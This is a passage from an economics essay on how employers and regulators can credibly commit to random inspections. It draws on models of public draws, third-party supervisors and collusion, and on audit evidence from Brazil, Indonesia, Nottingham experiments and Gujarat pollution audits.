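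A public draw makes it easier to punish an employer for skipping an inspection. Strausz doubted that a court could verify whether an employer had randomised as its contract required, but a court can easily look up a beacon value and check whether the inspection took place. A contract that fined the employer 13 for each skipped inspection would make it worthwhile to obey the draw even on the last day. The fine should probably go to the employee, because an employee who has worked loses nothing when the employer skips an inspection and would otherwise have little reason to complain.

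### Whether it is worth the trouble

Wagner and Knoepfle object that inspectors rarely use a public draw and that it can be "a rather involved process in practice". They were thinking of draws based on natural random events, such as changes in sunspots, and of lotteries that the two sides run together.

Election officials, at least, have accepted the trouble of a public draw. Colorado has run risk-limiting audits in every election since 2017. According to Texas Border Business' *Texas Secretary of State Begins Mandated Election Audits Following Nov. 3 Vote* (2026), 16 states besides Texas run similar audits, though not necessarily with dice. But the law often requires these audits, and they are mainly meant to find counting errors, not to keep a reluctant inspector to its promises. Brazil's federal government, which has chosen municipalities to audit by public lottery, is closer to the employer's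 situation. Judging by these examples, Wagner and Knoepfle's 2021 observation that few inspectors of private firms hold public draws is probably still true.

The complaint that the process is too complicated now seems weaker. Rolling 20 dice takes a few minutes. Karamuk and colleagues sealed a list of 100,000 items in a fifth of a second on a laptop and could check a receipt in about the same time. They also tested registration with three servers. When the sender set the timing by its own clock as well as the beacon's feed, all three servers accepted the list in 126 of 140 trials. The failures occurred only when the researchers deliberately spread the submissions over 2.5 seconds or more. Under their strictest rule, an audit fails if even one required server never registers the list. They ran these tests on a local network, and nobody has yet used the current version in a real audit.

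Agreeing on the rules beforehand is harder, including which servers count, what happens if one is down and who compares the list with the payroll. An employer dealing with its own staff could manage with a published list, a fixed time each evening and a short program. Even then, most employees would rely on a colleague or a union to check a digital signature. Wagner and Knoepfle think an impartial third party is the most convincing source of shared randomness.

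## The case for a third party

A third party is someone other than the employer or the employee, such as a notary, an inspection firm or a regulator, who runs the draw, carries out the inspection, or both. It could also pay for the inspection. These are three separate jobs, and an employer that hands over the wrong one may be just as tempted to skip inspections as before.

### Making the draw

Suppose a notary draws a number after work each day and tells both sides whether the employer has to inspect. The employee can then spot a skipped inspection, as with a lottery number or a beacon, but has to trust the notary instead of checking a hash. If the notary tells only the employer, the employee knows no more than under a private draw.

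The notary doesn't make inspections cheaper, so skipping one still saves the employer 12. The penalty for skipping therefore has to be at least 12, as with the fine for ignoring a public draw. The notary could take it from a deposit the employer pays in advance.

This works only if the notary can observe both the draw and the inspection. A notary who saw the inspections but not the draw could only penalise the employer for every day it didn't inspect. If the penalty were 12, the employer would get 28 whether it inspected or not. If the penalty were any higher, it would inspect every day and again get 28. That is also the most it could earn from its reputation with a private draw. A notary who saw the draw but noticed only one skipped inspection in ten would have to charge 120 for each one discovered.

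Preventing unscheduled inspections takes a larger penalty. An employer that is certain someone is shirking can spend 12 on an inspection and save a wage of 60, so it gains 48 by inspecting when the draw did not require it. The notary could charge the employer 48 for each unscheduled inspection. A simpler solution would be to agree that the employer may withhold a wage only after an inspection that the draw required.

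### Paying for the inspection

Hiring an outside firm to inspect does little if the employer pays 12 per visit and decides when to call, because the employer still saves 12 by not calling. The firm's dated reports would help a notary check that visits took place, but they give the employer no reason to order a visit.

Suppose instead that somebody else, such as an insurer or a trade association, reimburses the employer for each inspection. There is no commitment and no penalty, so the two sides play the simultaneous game with a cheaper inspection:

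| Reimbursement per inspection | Days with an inspection | Days the employee shirks | Employer's payoff | Employer's payoff less the reimbursements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 25% | 10% | 30 | 28.5 |
| 10 | 25% | 3.3% | 36.7 | 34.2 |
| 12 | 25% or more | 0% | 40 | 37 or less |
| 14 | 100% | 0% | 42 | 28 |

With a reimbursement of 10, inspecting an employee who works still costs the employer 2, so the employer would skip every inspection if it were sure of finding nothing. The employee therefore shirks on one day in 30, which is just enough to keep the employer inspecting. Partial reimbursement prevents most of the shirking, even though the employer is still tempted to skip inspections.

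At 14, the employer makes a profit of 2 on each inspection and inspects every day, although inspecting one day in four would deter the employee just as well. At exactly 12, the employer is willing to follow the draw but equally willing to inspect more often.

Wagner and Knoepfle point out that reimbursement solves the problem only if the payer knows precisely how much money and effort an inspection takes. This is hard to know. If inspections cost a manager 10 on quiet days and 14 on busy ones, a reimbursement of 12 would lead the manager to inspect on every quiet day and never on a busy one. Employees can usually tell when their manager is busy, so they could predict the inspections.

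### Separating the plan from the inspection

Wagner and Knoepfle instead propose that one body decide when inspections take place and another carry them out at its own expense. In a company, the compliance manager could order the inspections and outside practitioners could do them. The body that sets the schedule then saves nothing by cancelling an inspection, and the inspectors, who would save 12, have no authority to cancel.

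Their example is German bank supervision. They wrote in 2021, citing a 2016 document from the German financial supervisor BaFin, that either the European Central Bank or BaFin schedules a bank's audits, depending on the bank's size, and that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, always carries them out.

The arrangement also exposes skipped inspections, because each one leaves an order without a matching report. But a planner that doesn't bear the cost of inspections may order too many. Like the employer that gets 14 for each inspection, it has no reason to stop at one day in four, and even a faint suspicion would justify another visit. A fixed quota would solve this, since a planner with 25 inspections to allocate among 100 employees cannot order a 26th. The inspectors might still turn up and barely look, which the planner's records would not reveal.

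### A manager paid on public totals

A quota still lets the planner choose whom to inspect. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, study this problem for a government that audits income tax and wants to maximise its citizens' total welfare. The public can verify the audit programme's overall totals but has no detailed information about how the government divides its audit budget, so the government can commit only to the totals.

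If the government keeps control of the audits, committing to the totals achieves less welfare than full commitment would. But if it hands control to a manager and pays the manager according to those same totals, it can reach the full-commitment level. Outsiders learn no more than before, so the improvement comes from giving the decision to someone with different interests.

The employer's game suggests why a third party can help. Suppose the employer has promised 25 inspections a day and suspects a few of its 100 employees. It saves a wage of 60 each time it moves an inspection from an employee who is working to one who is shirking, so it is tempted to depart from the draw. A manager who receives a fixed salary for completing 25 inspections, and loses some of it for each one missing, has no reason to skip an inspection or to target anyone on the employer's behalf.

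This version relies on the manager following the draw when indifferent, so even a small favour to a friend could upset it. The public salary scheme is also a commitment only if the employer cannot secretly pay the manager more. If the employer could offer 30 for each inspection that the manager redirected to a likely shirker, both would profit whenever the guess was right.

### A supervisor with a reward

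Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, comes closer to the employer's own problem. An employer wants an employee to make an effort that the employer cannot see. It can monitor the employee itself or hire a supervisor who is no better at monitoring. Whoever monitors learns the result privately, and neither the employer nor the supervisor can commit to monitoring. Strausz finds that hiring the supervisor is profitable, for two reasons.

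He calls the first the incentive effect, meaning that the employer can regulate incentives better when somebody else monitors. An employer that inspects for itself gains only the wage of 60 from a catch, so the employee shirks one day in five. With a supervisor, it can instead choose the reward for a catch. If the supervisor bears the cost of 12 and earns 240 for each shirker caught, inspecting breaks even when the employee shirks on 12/240, or 5%, of days.

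The supervisor still inspects one day in four, because that rate makes the employee indifferent between working and shirking. Rewards cost the employer an average of 0.25 × 0.05 × 240 = 3 a day, the same as paying for the inspections directly. The employer's payoff is 37 − 85 × 0.05 = 32.75, compared with 20 when it inspects for itself. A reward of 1,200 would reduce shirking to 1% and raise the payoff to 36.15. Even larger rewards could bring the payoff as close to 37 as the employer liked, without anyone committing to a draw.

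Strausz's second reason is the commitment effect. With a supervisor, the employer can commit to a wider range of wage structures. For example, it might want to promise a bonus to employees who are found working during an inspection. An employer that did its own inspections could avoid paying the bonus by hiding a good result. A supervisor doesn't pay the bonus, so it has no such reason to hide the result.

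### A mediator who keeps the report secret

In Khalil's model, a buyer who cannot see a producer's costs has a reason to audit claims of high costs only if some of them are false. Pollrich adds a mediator who controls what the buyer knows when deciding whether to audit. The mediator neither audits nor pays for audits.

The producer reports low or high costs to the mediator in confidence. The mediator then picks a contract at random, with odds that depend on the report. Two of the three contracts, one for each cost level, do not lead to an audit. The mediator can assign the third, the audit contract, after either report. The buyer sees the contract but not the report. After production and payment, the mediator recommends an audit if the producer has the audit contract.

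Suppose an audit costs 12, the penalty is 60, and half of the 1,000 producers have low costs and half have high costs. The mediator gives the audit contract to 40% of those who report high costs and 10% of those who report low costs. If everyone tells the truth, 200 high-cost and 50 low-cost producers receive it. The contract imposes the penalty on anyone found to have low costs, so one in five of these audits brings in 60. The average audit therefore brings in 12, which just covers its cost, so the buyer is willing to follow the mediator's recommendation.

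The 50 low-cost producers pay the penalty even though they told the truth. A false report of high costs would raise their chance of an audit from 10% to 40%, which discourages lying. The rest of the contract has to pay them enough to make taking part worthwhile.

The scheme would fail if the buyer saw the reports. The buyer would audit the 50 producers who had reported low costs, collect the penalties and leave the other 200 alone. Low-cost producers would then claim high costs to avoid an audit.

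The mediator improves on Khalil's random audits when a low-cost producer falsely claims high costs and escapes the audit. Under Khalil's contract, that producer makes only the quantity intended for high-cost producers. Pollrich shows that the mediator can assign the larger, efficient quantity instead without weakening the buyer's reason to audit.

The mediator does not fully replace commitment. In a numerical example, Pollrich sets the cost of an audit at 0.01. A buyer with full commitment would use audits if the penalty were above 0.01, whereas a buyer with only a mediator needs a penalty of about 0.076. The mediator improves the buyer's outcome only if the penalty is above about 0.239, because up to that point the buyer could do equally well by offering the producer a simple choice of contracts. A machine that randomly garbles the producer's message could replace a human mediator.

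In the employer's daily game, a mediator who only advised both sides would not change the outcome. The employer will follow advice to inspect only if the employee shirks on at least 20% of the days when that advice is given, and advice not to inspect only if the employee shirks on at most 20% of the other days. So shirking must be at least as common on inspection days as on other days. But the employee will follow advice to work only if the chance of inspection is at least 25%, and advice to shirk only if it is at most 25%. So inspections must be at least as common on working days as on shirking days. Both conditions can hold only if shirking and inspection are unrelated, with shirking at 20% and inspections at 25%, as they are without a mediator. Pollrich's mediator can do better because the producer has private information to report and the contract can vary with it.

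Pollrich also points out that Melumad and Mookherjee compare delegation with a government that uses only a restricted set of contracts. If that government could use a mediator, it might need an independent audit manager less than their comparison suggests.

### Whether the temptation only moves

The main objection to using a third party is that it would also like to save the cost of an inspection. Wagner and Knoepfle make this point about handing the whole job to an independent agency. If the agency draws in private and pays for its own inspections, it can skip one and claim that the draw didn't require it.

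Such an agency could make matters worse. Suppose the employer pays an inspection firm a flat 3 a day to run the draw and do the inspections. The firm saves 12 by skipping an inspection, and unlike the employer it doesn't lose a wage when an employee shirks. It therefore never inspects, however much shirking it expects, so the employee always shirks. The employer loses 63 a day, whereas it would have made 20 by inspecting for itself without any commitment.

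Paying the firm for the shirkers it catches restores an incentive to inspect, but it cannot make the firm deter everyone. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical study of how an authority can motivate whoever does its monitoring, gives a general reason. It finds that if several levels of monitoring would lead to the same number of detected offences, the authority can only get its delegate to choose the lowest, even with unlimited money for rewards.

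In the employer's game, a firm known to inspect 25% of the time catches nobody, because the employee works. A firm that never inspects also catches nobody, so any payment based on catches would be the same for both, and the firm that never inspects saves 3 a day. The supervisor with a reward of 240 has a reason to inspect only because the employee still shirks on one day in 20.

An employer that wants no shirking must therefore pay for something other than catches. It could pay for completed visits, if it can verify them, but thoroughness is harder to verify. Iossa and Legros (2004), in *Auditing and Property Rights*, consider an auditor whose effort and findings outsiders cannot observe. The auditor estimates the future value of an asset, such as a forest or an electricity network, that somebody else has been managing. The owner must motivate the manager to look after the asset, and the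 auditor to investigate it and report honestly.

Iossa and Legros propose giving the auditor an option to buy the right to use the asset at a fixed price. An auditor who didn't investigate could pay too much for a poor asset. If the auditor reports a high value and buys, the previous manager receives a payment, which rewards good care. They compare this with Argentina's electricity concessions, which ran for 95 years but came up for bidding every ten. A firm that outbid the incumbent had to pay its bid to the incumbent. The method could suit a building or a network, but an employer checking a day's work has no comparable asset to sell to the inspector.

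### When the inspector and the employee collude

An inspector may also accept bribes. Suppose the supervisor's reward for reporting a shirker is 30, and an employee who is reported loses a wage of 60. Any bribe between 30 and 60 then leaves both better off. With a bribe of 30, a caught shirker still keeps 30. At a 0.25 chance of inspection, shirking is therefore worth 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5, more than the 45 from working. The chance of inspection would have to double to 0.5 to deter it.

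The employer could outbid the employee by raising the reward to 60 or more. But a large reward encourages another fraud, in which the employee agrees to shirk and the supervisor reports it. At a reward of 240, they would have 228 to share after the cost of the inspection, compared with the 45 the employee gets by working. This fraud pays better than honest work whenever the reward is above 57, so with these numbers no reward prevents both kinds of collusion.

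For this reason, Strausz adds collusion to his model, so that the limit on rewards comes from the model itself. He finds that collusion weakens the commitment effect, because the employer can commit to fewer wage structures, but delegation stays profitable through the incentive effect. A corruptible supervisor can therefore be better than none, though this doesn't show that the employer can get everything it would have with full commitment.

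In Strausz's model, the employer can adjust wages as well as rewards. To see how that may help in the employer's game, suppose the employer pays the wage of 60, plus a fee of 12 to the supervisor, only when the supervisor produces proof that the employee worked. If nobody can forge the proof, the supervisor and employee get nothing by shirking together. The employer could not credibly make this promise if it did its own inspections, because it would save 60 by hiding the proof. But the supervisor now has to inspect every day, so the employer earns 28. A dishonest supervisor could also threaten to withhold the proof unless the employee paid up.

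Much therefore depends on whether a corrupt supervisor can invent evidence or only hide it. Kessler (2000), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, finds that if a colluding supervisor can only hide evidence, the employer can do as well as with an honest supervisor. In that model, sufficiently accurate monitoring achieves the best possible outcome however often it occurs, even though punishments are limited.

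The employer can also make a bribe harder to negotiate. Ortner and Chassang (2016) study investigations in which a suspect can pay the investigator to destroy evidence. They suggest randomising the investigator's reward and telling only the investigator the amount. Suppose the supervisor's reward is equally likely to be 20 or 40, instead of always 30. A caught employee who makes a single offer of 20 succeeds half the time, and one who offers 40 always succeeds but keeps 20. Either way, the employee keeps 20 on average, compared with 30 when the reward was known. With the same average reward, the inspection rate needed to deter shirking falls from 0.5 to 0.375. They caution that whether random rewards are best depends on what private information the suspect and the investigator already have.

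An employer might still prefer a corruptible supervisor to none. *Relational incentive contracts with collusion* examines supervisors and workers who rely on informal promises, including promises of kickbacks. The possibility of collusion makes delegation costly for the employer. But if workers doubt the employer's own promises, the supervisor's greater credibility can be worth more than the kickbacks cost.

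## Whether announced odds deter, and whether monitors keep to them

The case for announced odds depends on the assumption that an employee who believes there is a 0.25 chance of inspection will work. Public draws and third parties are needed only if an employer left to itself would not keep to those odds. Researchers have tested the first assumption in the field, mostly on local politicians, and have studied how monitors behave when free to choose, mostly in the laboratory.

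### Brazil's public lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government set up an audit office, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), which soon began to pick municipalities by lottery and audit their use of federal money. By February 2015 it had held 40 lotteries and carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, 2017). The CGU held the draws in public in Brasília, alongside the national lottery. It used the same machinery as a popular money lottery, and television carried the results (Zamboni and Litschig, *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, 2018).

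A typical draw picked 60 municipalities, state by state, from those with up to 500,000 inhabitants. The CGU's headquarters then chose at random which projects to inspect in each municipality and sent 10 to 15 auditors there for a week or two. The auditors could not add projects themselves, so if they found clear evidence of corruption elsewhere, they had to ask headquarters for a new order. The CGU put its reports online and sent them to prosecutors, the federal police and the local council.

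A municipality's chance of an audit averaged 1.3% per lottery. Over a mayor's term, the chance ranged from 8.6% in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro, but no mayor could know this figure in advance. The number of lotteries depended on the federal budget, and the CGU held seven in some years and one in others. It also sometimes changed the number of municipalities drawn per state, and announced that number just before the draw.

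The lottery made it hard for the government to spare a friendly mayor, but it did not commit the government to a set number of audits. An employer would have the same freedom if it let everyone watch the draw but decided each morning whether to hold one.

Outsiders can at least test the draw for signs of targeting. Avis and colleagues compared municipalities that the CGU was auditing for the first time with those it had audited before. One of 15 characteristics differed at the 10% significance level, and chance alone would produce one or two. The auditors also inspected about the same number of projects in both groups, so the CGU does not seem to have been more lenient or stricter with places it had already audited.

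### A letter that raised the odds

The clearest test of stated odds was an experiment that Zamboni and Litschig designed with the CGU. In May 2009 the CGU randomly picked 120 municipalities, announced the list and told their mayors by letter that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later. That raised their annual risk of an audit from about 5% to about 25%, while the risk for the other 5,400 or so municipalities stayed about the same.

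In May 2010 the CGU drew 30 municipalities from the high-risk group and 30 from the rest. For some comparisons, Zamboni and Litschig added 60 municipalities that the CGU had drawn from the rest two months earlier.

The higher audit risk reduced corruption in purchases of goods and services. The share of audited money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15. Most of the improvement came from purchases in which officials could restrict competition and choose the supplier. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with, and the higher risk did not change that.

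In health care, the extra audit risk had no measurable effect, although patients often reported closed clinics or missing doctors. Zamboni and Litschig point out that health workers risked losing their jobs at most, whereas procurement officials could also face fines and prison. An auditor can also use the paperwork to prove that a purchase was rigged, but cannot easily establish whether a clinic was open on a given afternoon.

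The employer's game gives the same result if punishment is unlikely to follow an inspection. Suppose an employee caught shirking loses the wage of 60 only one time in five. Even if the employer inspected every day, a shirker would lose only 12 on average, less than the 15 saved in effort, so no announced odds would deter shirking.

The higher risk of inspection also had no effect on a cash transfer programme for poor families, but households and local administrators there were already following the rules. Zamboni and Litschig suggest that neighbours and programme managers can easily see a family's income and number of children, so cheats already ran a high risk of being caught.

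They could not rule out that officials had moved their corruption to non-federal money or put it off until the risk fell again. Officials can also respond to an audit threat without becoming more honest. Ramos (2018), in *Estimating the nature of political corruption*, finds that Brazilian mayors facing a higher probability of an audit asked for less money for infrastructure projects. An employee might likewise avoid the tasks that an inspector can check.

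### What a past audit changes

Avis and colleagues instead asked whether an audit makes a municipality less corrupt later. They used lotteries held between July 2006 and March 2013. Because the CGU picked municipalities at random, any systematic difference between those it had audited before and those it had not should come from the earlier audit.

Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the municipalities with an earlier audit. They found no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed documents. The average municipality received 15 million reais a year in federal transfers, and the researchers estimated that officials diverted about 30% of that. An 8% reduction would therefore be worth about 355,000 reais a year.

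This is hard to explain if mayors already know the odds, because both groups in the comparison faced the same chance of an audit, and being drawn in one fair lottery doesn't change the odds in the next. Avis and colleagues suggest that mayors did not know how many lotteries to expect and judged the risk from what happened to them and their neighbours.

The pattern among neighbours fits this explanation. Each additional neighbouring municipality with an audit reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with a local AM radio station and by 10.4% in places with local television. Places without local media showed no sign of an effect. Mayors also seem to have learned a little through their parties, since each audit of a mayor from the same party and state was associated with a further 0.4% reduction.

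But mayors may instead have learned how damaging an audit can be. A past audit raised the chance of a later police crackdown or conviction by about 20%. When Avis and colleagues fitted a model of mayors' and voters' behaviour to the data, fear of legal consequences accounted for 72% of the reduction in corruption. The results were very similar when they assumed that mayors learn how damaging an audit is instead of how likely it is.

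Mayors might also have become better at hiding corruption. Avis and colleagues found no shift between embezzlement, rigged contracts and inflated invoices, and auditors did not find less corruption when they returned to the same sectors. These findings make better concealment a less likely explanation, though Avis and colleagues accept that they cannot rule it out.

Every municipality in the comparison was already subject to the lottery, so the 8% does not measure the effect of the whole programme. The fitted model predicts that raising the audit probability by a tenth would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors, who cannot run again. Those predictions depend on the model's assumptions, whereas the 2009 letters actually changed the odds.

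The Brazilian results suggest that a public draw is not enough on its own to make employees feel the risk, so the employer should probably also publicise the inspections that follow.

### The odds or the auditor

Benjamin Olken's 2007 experiment in Indonesia tested a much larger change in audit risk, across more than 600 village road projects. Before building began, Olken randomly assigned villages to different chances of a government audit. Zamboni and Litschig report that raising the chance from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points. Missing spending was the gap between what a village claimed to have spent on its road and what independent engineers estimated the road should have cost.

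Avis and colleagues put the share of missing money at 24%, so about two-thirds of that was still missing when an audit was certain. According to them, Olken's explanation is that the audits mostly uncovered mismanagement rather than theft. The employer's game leaves out this problem because its inspections always detect shirking.

Olken's result is also weak evidence about lotteries, because a village that expects an audit for certain has to trust that the auditors will come, but not that a draw is fair.

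The threat of an audit can fail to change behaviour even when the audit is certain. In a study in Ghana by Dizon-Ross, Dupas and Robinson (2017), health facilities that distributed bed nets were told that they would be audited and that the programme might close if there were irregularities. Zamboni and Litschig report that the threat had no effect, but that the facilities were mostly following the rules anyway. They add that the auditors in Indonesia had a record of uncovering corruption, whereas the auditor in Ghana was a non-governmental organisation with no such record. The auditor's credibility may therefore matter as well as the odds, though the two countries differ in too many other ways to be sure.

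The Brazilian letter experiment shows that higher odds reduced some kinds of corruption when the draw was public, but not how much of that deterrence came from trust in the draw. The same agency used the same kind of public lottery for the high-risk group and for everyone else, so mayors in both groups had similar grounds for trusting it. It is therefore unclear from the experiment whether a private draw with the same odds would have worked as well.

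In a direct test, researchers would promise two groups the same 25% chance of an audit. One group would watch the draw, and the auditors would draw in private for the other. If both groups behaved equally well at first, the researchers would have to continue for several rounds, since people may trust a private draw until they have a reason not to. None of the experiments in Brazil, Indonesia or Ghana made this comparison.

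### Employers in the laboratory

In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (2016), Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues had 178 people at the University of Nottingham play the employer's game for money. Each person kept the same role and partner for at least 70 rounds. In every round, one partner chose whether to inspect while the other chose whether to work, and both then saw what had happened.

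In their version, output was worth 40, the wage was 20, and effort and an inspection cost 15 each. The formulas g/w and h/w therefore give inspection and shirking rates of 75% each. The employers inspected 70% of the time overall, settling at about 75% in the last third of the experiment, but the employees shirked only 46% of the time.

At a shirking rate of 46%, inspecting would bring the employer an average of 20.8, compared with 26.6 for not inspecting. Both figures include fixed amounts that the researchers added to keep payoffs positive. An employer who knew this rate and considered only the current round would never have inspected. Participants who inspected may have hoped to influence the same employee's later choices, or may have disliked being cheated. Some pairs may also have had much more shirking than others, which the averages don't show.

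So these employers skipped inspections less readily than the theory would suggest, but they still did much worse than an employer that could commit. If employees had believed in announced odds of 0.75 and worked, the employer would have averaged 33.75. At the observed rates it would have averaged about 22.5, assuming the two sides' choices were unrelated, compared with 15 in the one-round equilibrium.

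Nosenzo and colleagues then let some employers reward or punish employees at the end of a round. The employer could spend up to 5 points, and each point raised or lowered the employee's earnings by 3. Some employers could do this only after an inspection, and others after any round.

| What the employer could do | Rounds with an inspection | Rounds in which the employee shirked |
|---|---|---|
| Only inspect or not | 70% | 46% |
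| Punish after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Reward after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Punish after any round | 55% | 29% |
| Reward after any round | 32% | 15% |

These employers often paid to punish or reward, although a selfish employer playing a single round would never do so, and the extra options should then change nothing. Employers who could punish only after an inspection did so 62% of the time when they caught someone shirking. Those who could reward after any round did so 95% of the time when the employee had worked without an inspection, and usually gave the maximum.

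Punishment raised only the employer's earnings, while rewards raised both parties' earnings. In further sessions where employers could use either, they relied mainly on rewards.

Rewards worked without inspections in the experiment because both sides saw the payoffs after each round, so the employer knew whether the employee had worked even if it had not inspected. Many real employers can find this out only by inspecting, so they could not reward good work in this way. With that restriction, rewards and punishments reduced shirking equally, but employers who could punish needed fewer inspections.

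The employer in the experiment also never announces its odds. Nosenzo and colleagues therefore show how people inspect when they have made no promise, but not whether they would keep a promise if the draw called for an inspection costing them 15.

Zamboni and Litschig describe a study of a real monitoring programme in India, in which a non-governmental organisation recorded whether nurses had come to work at randomly selected public clinics. Absences fell at first, but after eighteen months the programme had become completely ineffective because its administrators had undermined it. The monitors kept recording attendance, but the people who were supposed to act on the records let the nurses off.

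### Choosing what to check

An inspector who must make a fixed number of checks can still choose them badly. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) tested this in another Nottingham experiment, reported in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* and based on Glazer and Rubinstein's model of a listener who can check only one of two facts.

One player, the sender, saw two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9. The hand was good if the numbers added up to at least 11. The sender told the receiver what the cards were, truthfully or not, and the receiver turned over one card before accepting or rejecting the hand. The sender earned a point if the receiver accepted, and the receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one.

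One of the best rules a receiver could commit to is to check whichever card the sender claims is higher and accept only if it really is 7 or more. If senders respond as cleverly as they can, this rule wrongly accepts some hands, such as a 7 and a 3, and wrongly rejects others, such as two 6s. It is wrong for 15 of the 81 possible hands, so the receiver is right 81% of the time.

In theory, a receiver can follow the best rule without committing to it. But when the sender claimed a good hand with two different cards, receivers checked the higher claim only about 65% of the time, and none always did. Their checks looked more like a random audit. They made the right decision 78% of the time, while a version of the best rule that also rejected false claims and hands that senders admitted were bad would have been right 85% of the time against the same senders.

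In other sessions, the sender chose which card to show. When the cards differed and senders claimed a good hand, they showed the higher card 96% of the time. Receivers were right 77% of the time, not significantly less often than when they chose the card themselves, which they had not done well.

Burdea and colleagues varied who controlled the check, but neither side ran a lottery. The check was free and compulsory, so the results are more about how well a monitor uses information than about whether it is willing to keep a promise.

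### What a strict lottery gives up

The card game also shows that random selection can make inspection less accurate. Suppose the receiver checks one card and accepts whenever the sender has claimed a good hand and the card matches the claim. Against the senders in the experiment, this rule would be right 79% of the time if the receiver picked the card at random, and 83% of the time if the receiver always checked the higher claim.

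The loss is larger if senders exploit random checks. Almost anyone with a bad hand can lie about one card and have an even chance of not being caught. Only a sender with two 1s would have to lie about both. Against such senders, the receiver would be right 73% of the time, compared with 81% under the best rule, which is predictable but directs the check to where the sender's claim is most informative.

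The strongest field evidence for discretion comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random. The plants complied only slightly more, and the random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator chose itself.

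When it could choose, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that its chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The estimate comes from a model they fitted to the experiment. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution. The study is good evidence that a regulator trying to reduce pollution can use what it knows. It is less informative about a regulator that wants to save money or protect a friend, and it did not compare a public draw with a private one.

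The employer can take a middle course between a lottery with equal odds and complete discretion by running separate lotteries for different groups. Suppose 80 of its 100 employees have an effort cost of 15, and the other 20 do harder work that costs them 30. The first group works if the chance of inspection is at least 0.25, and the second only if it is at least 0.5. A single lottery would have to inspect 50 people a day to deter everyone. Separate lotteries would need only 20 inspections in the first group and 10 in the second, which saves 240 a day.

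Both lotteries could still be public, but the employer would have to assign employees to groups by a published rule before each draw. Otherwise a manager could put anyone he disliked in the second group.

This works only for information that the employer has before the draw. If a customer complains after the draw, the employer could use a few extra inspections that it openly reserves for suspicion. These cannot reduce anyone's chance of inspection below the announced odds, as long as the employer still carries out every inspection that the lotteries require. Brazil similarly used both random and targeted checks. The CGU chose municipalities to audit by lottery, but it also ran 199 crackdowns on suspected corruption with the federal police, who used reports from the lottery audits to help choose their targets.

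## Whether outside parties keep audits honest

The auditors who visited Brazil's municipalities worked for the federal government, so a mayor could not hire, pay or dismiss them. Many outside inspectors are less independent. A factory that needs an environmental audit, or a company that needs its accounts checked, usually chooses and pays the auditor.

### Auditors who worked for the factories

The High Court of Gujarat set up such a system in 1996 because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing to control industrial pollution. Plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditors had to visit three times, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the state regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who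 filed false reports.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this system alongside their experiment with the regulator's own inspections. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

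To check the auditors, the researchers had engineering college staff measure the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors had reported that soot and dust in chimney gases were within the legal limit at 93% of plants, and between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants. The college staff found that 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that range just below it. Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings met the standard, compared with about 85% of the auditors'. So about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

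The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges did. Bribery cannot explain this, because a clean plant has no reason to pay for a false report. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than measuring. Like the employer when it skips an inspection, these auditors did not check, but they still filed a report.

### What the reform achieved

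The experiment covered 473 plants and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. The colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely the readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

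The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest auditors. The improvement was incomplete, because auditors still put 39% of soot and dust readings at the reformed plants just below the limit, where the back-checks found only 14%.

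The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. For organic waste in water, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of this difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

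Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants, or had their electricity cut off, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

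Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment applied all four parts to the same plants because there were too few plants to test each part separately, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that some parts would achieve little alone. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would still win business even with back-checks. If auditors were paid more without back-checks, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

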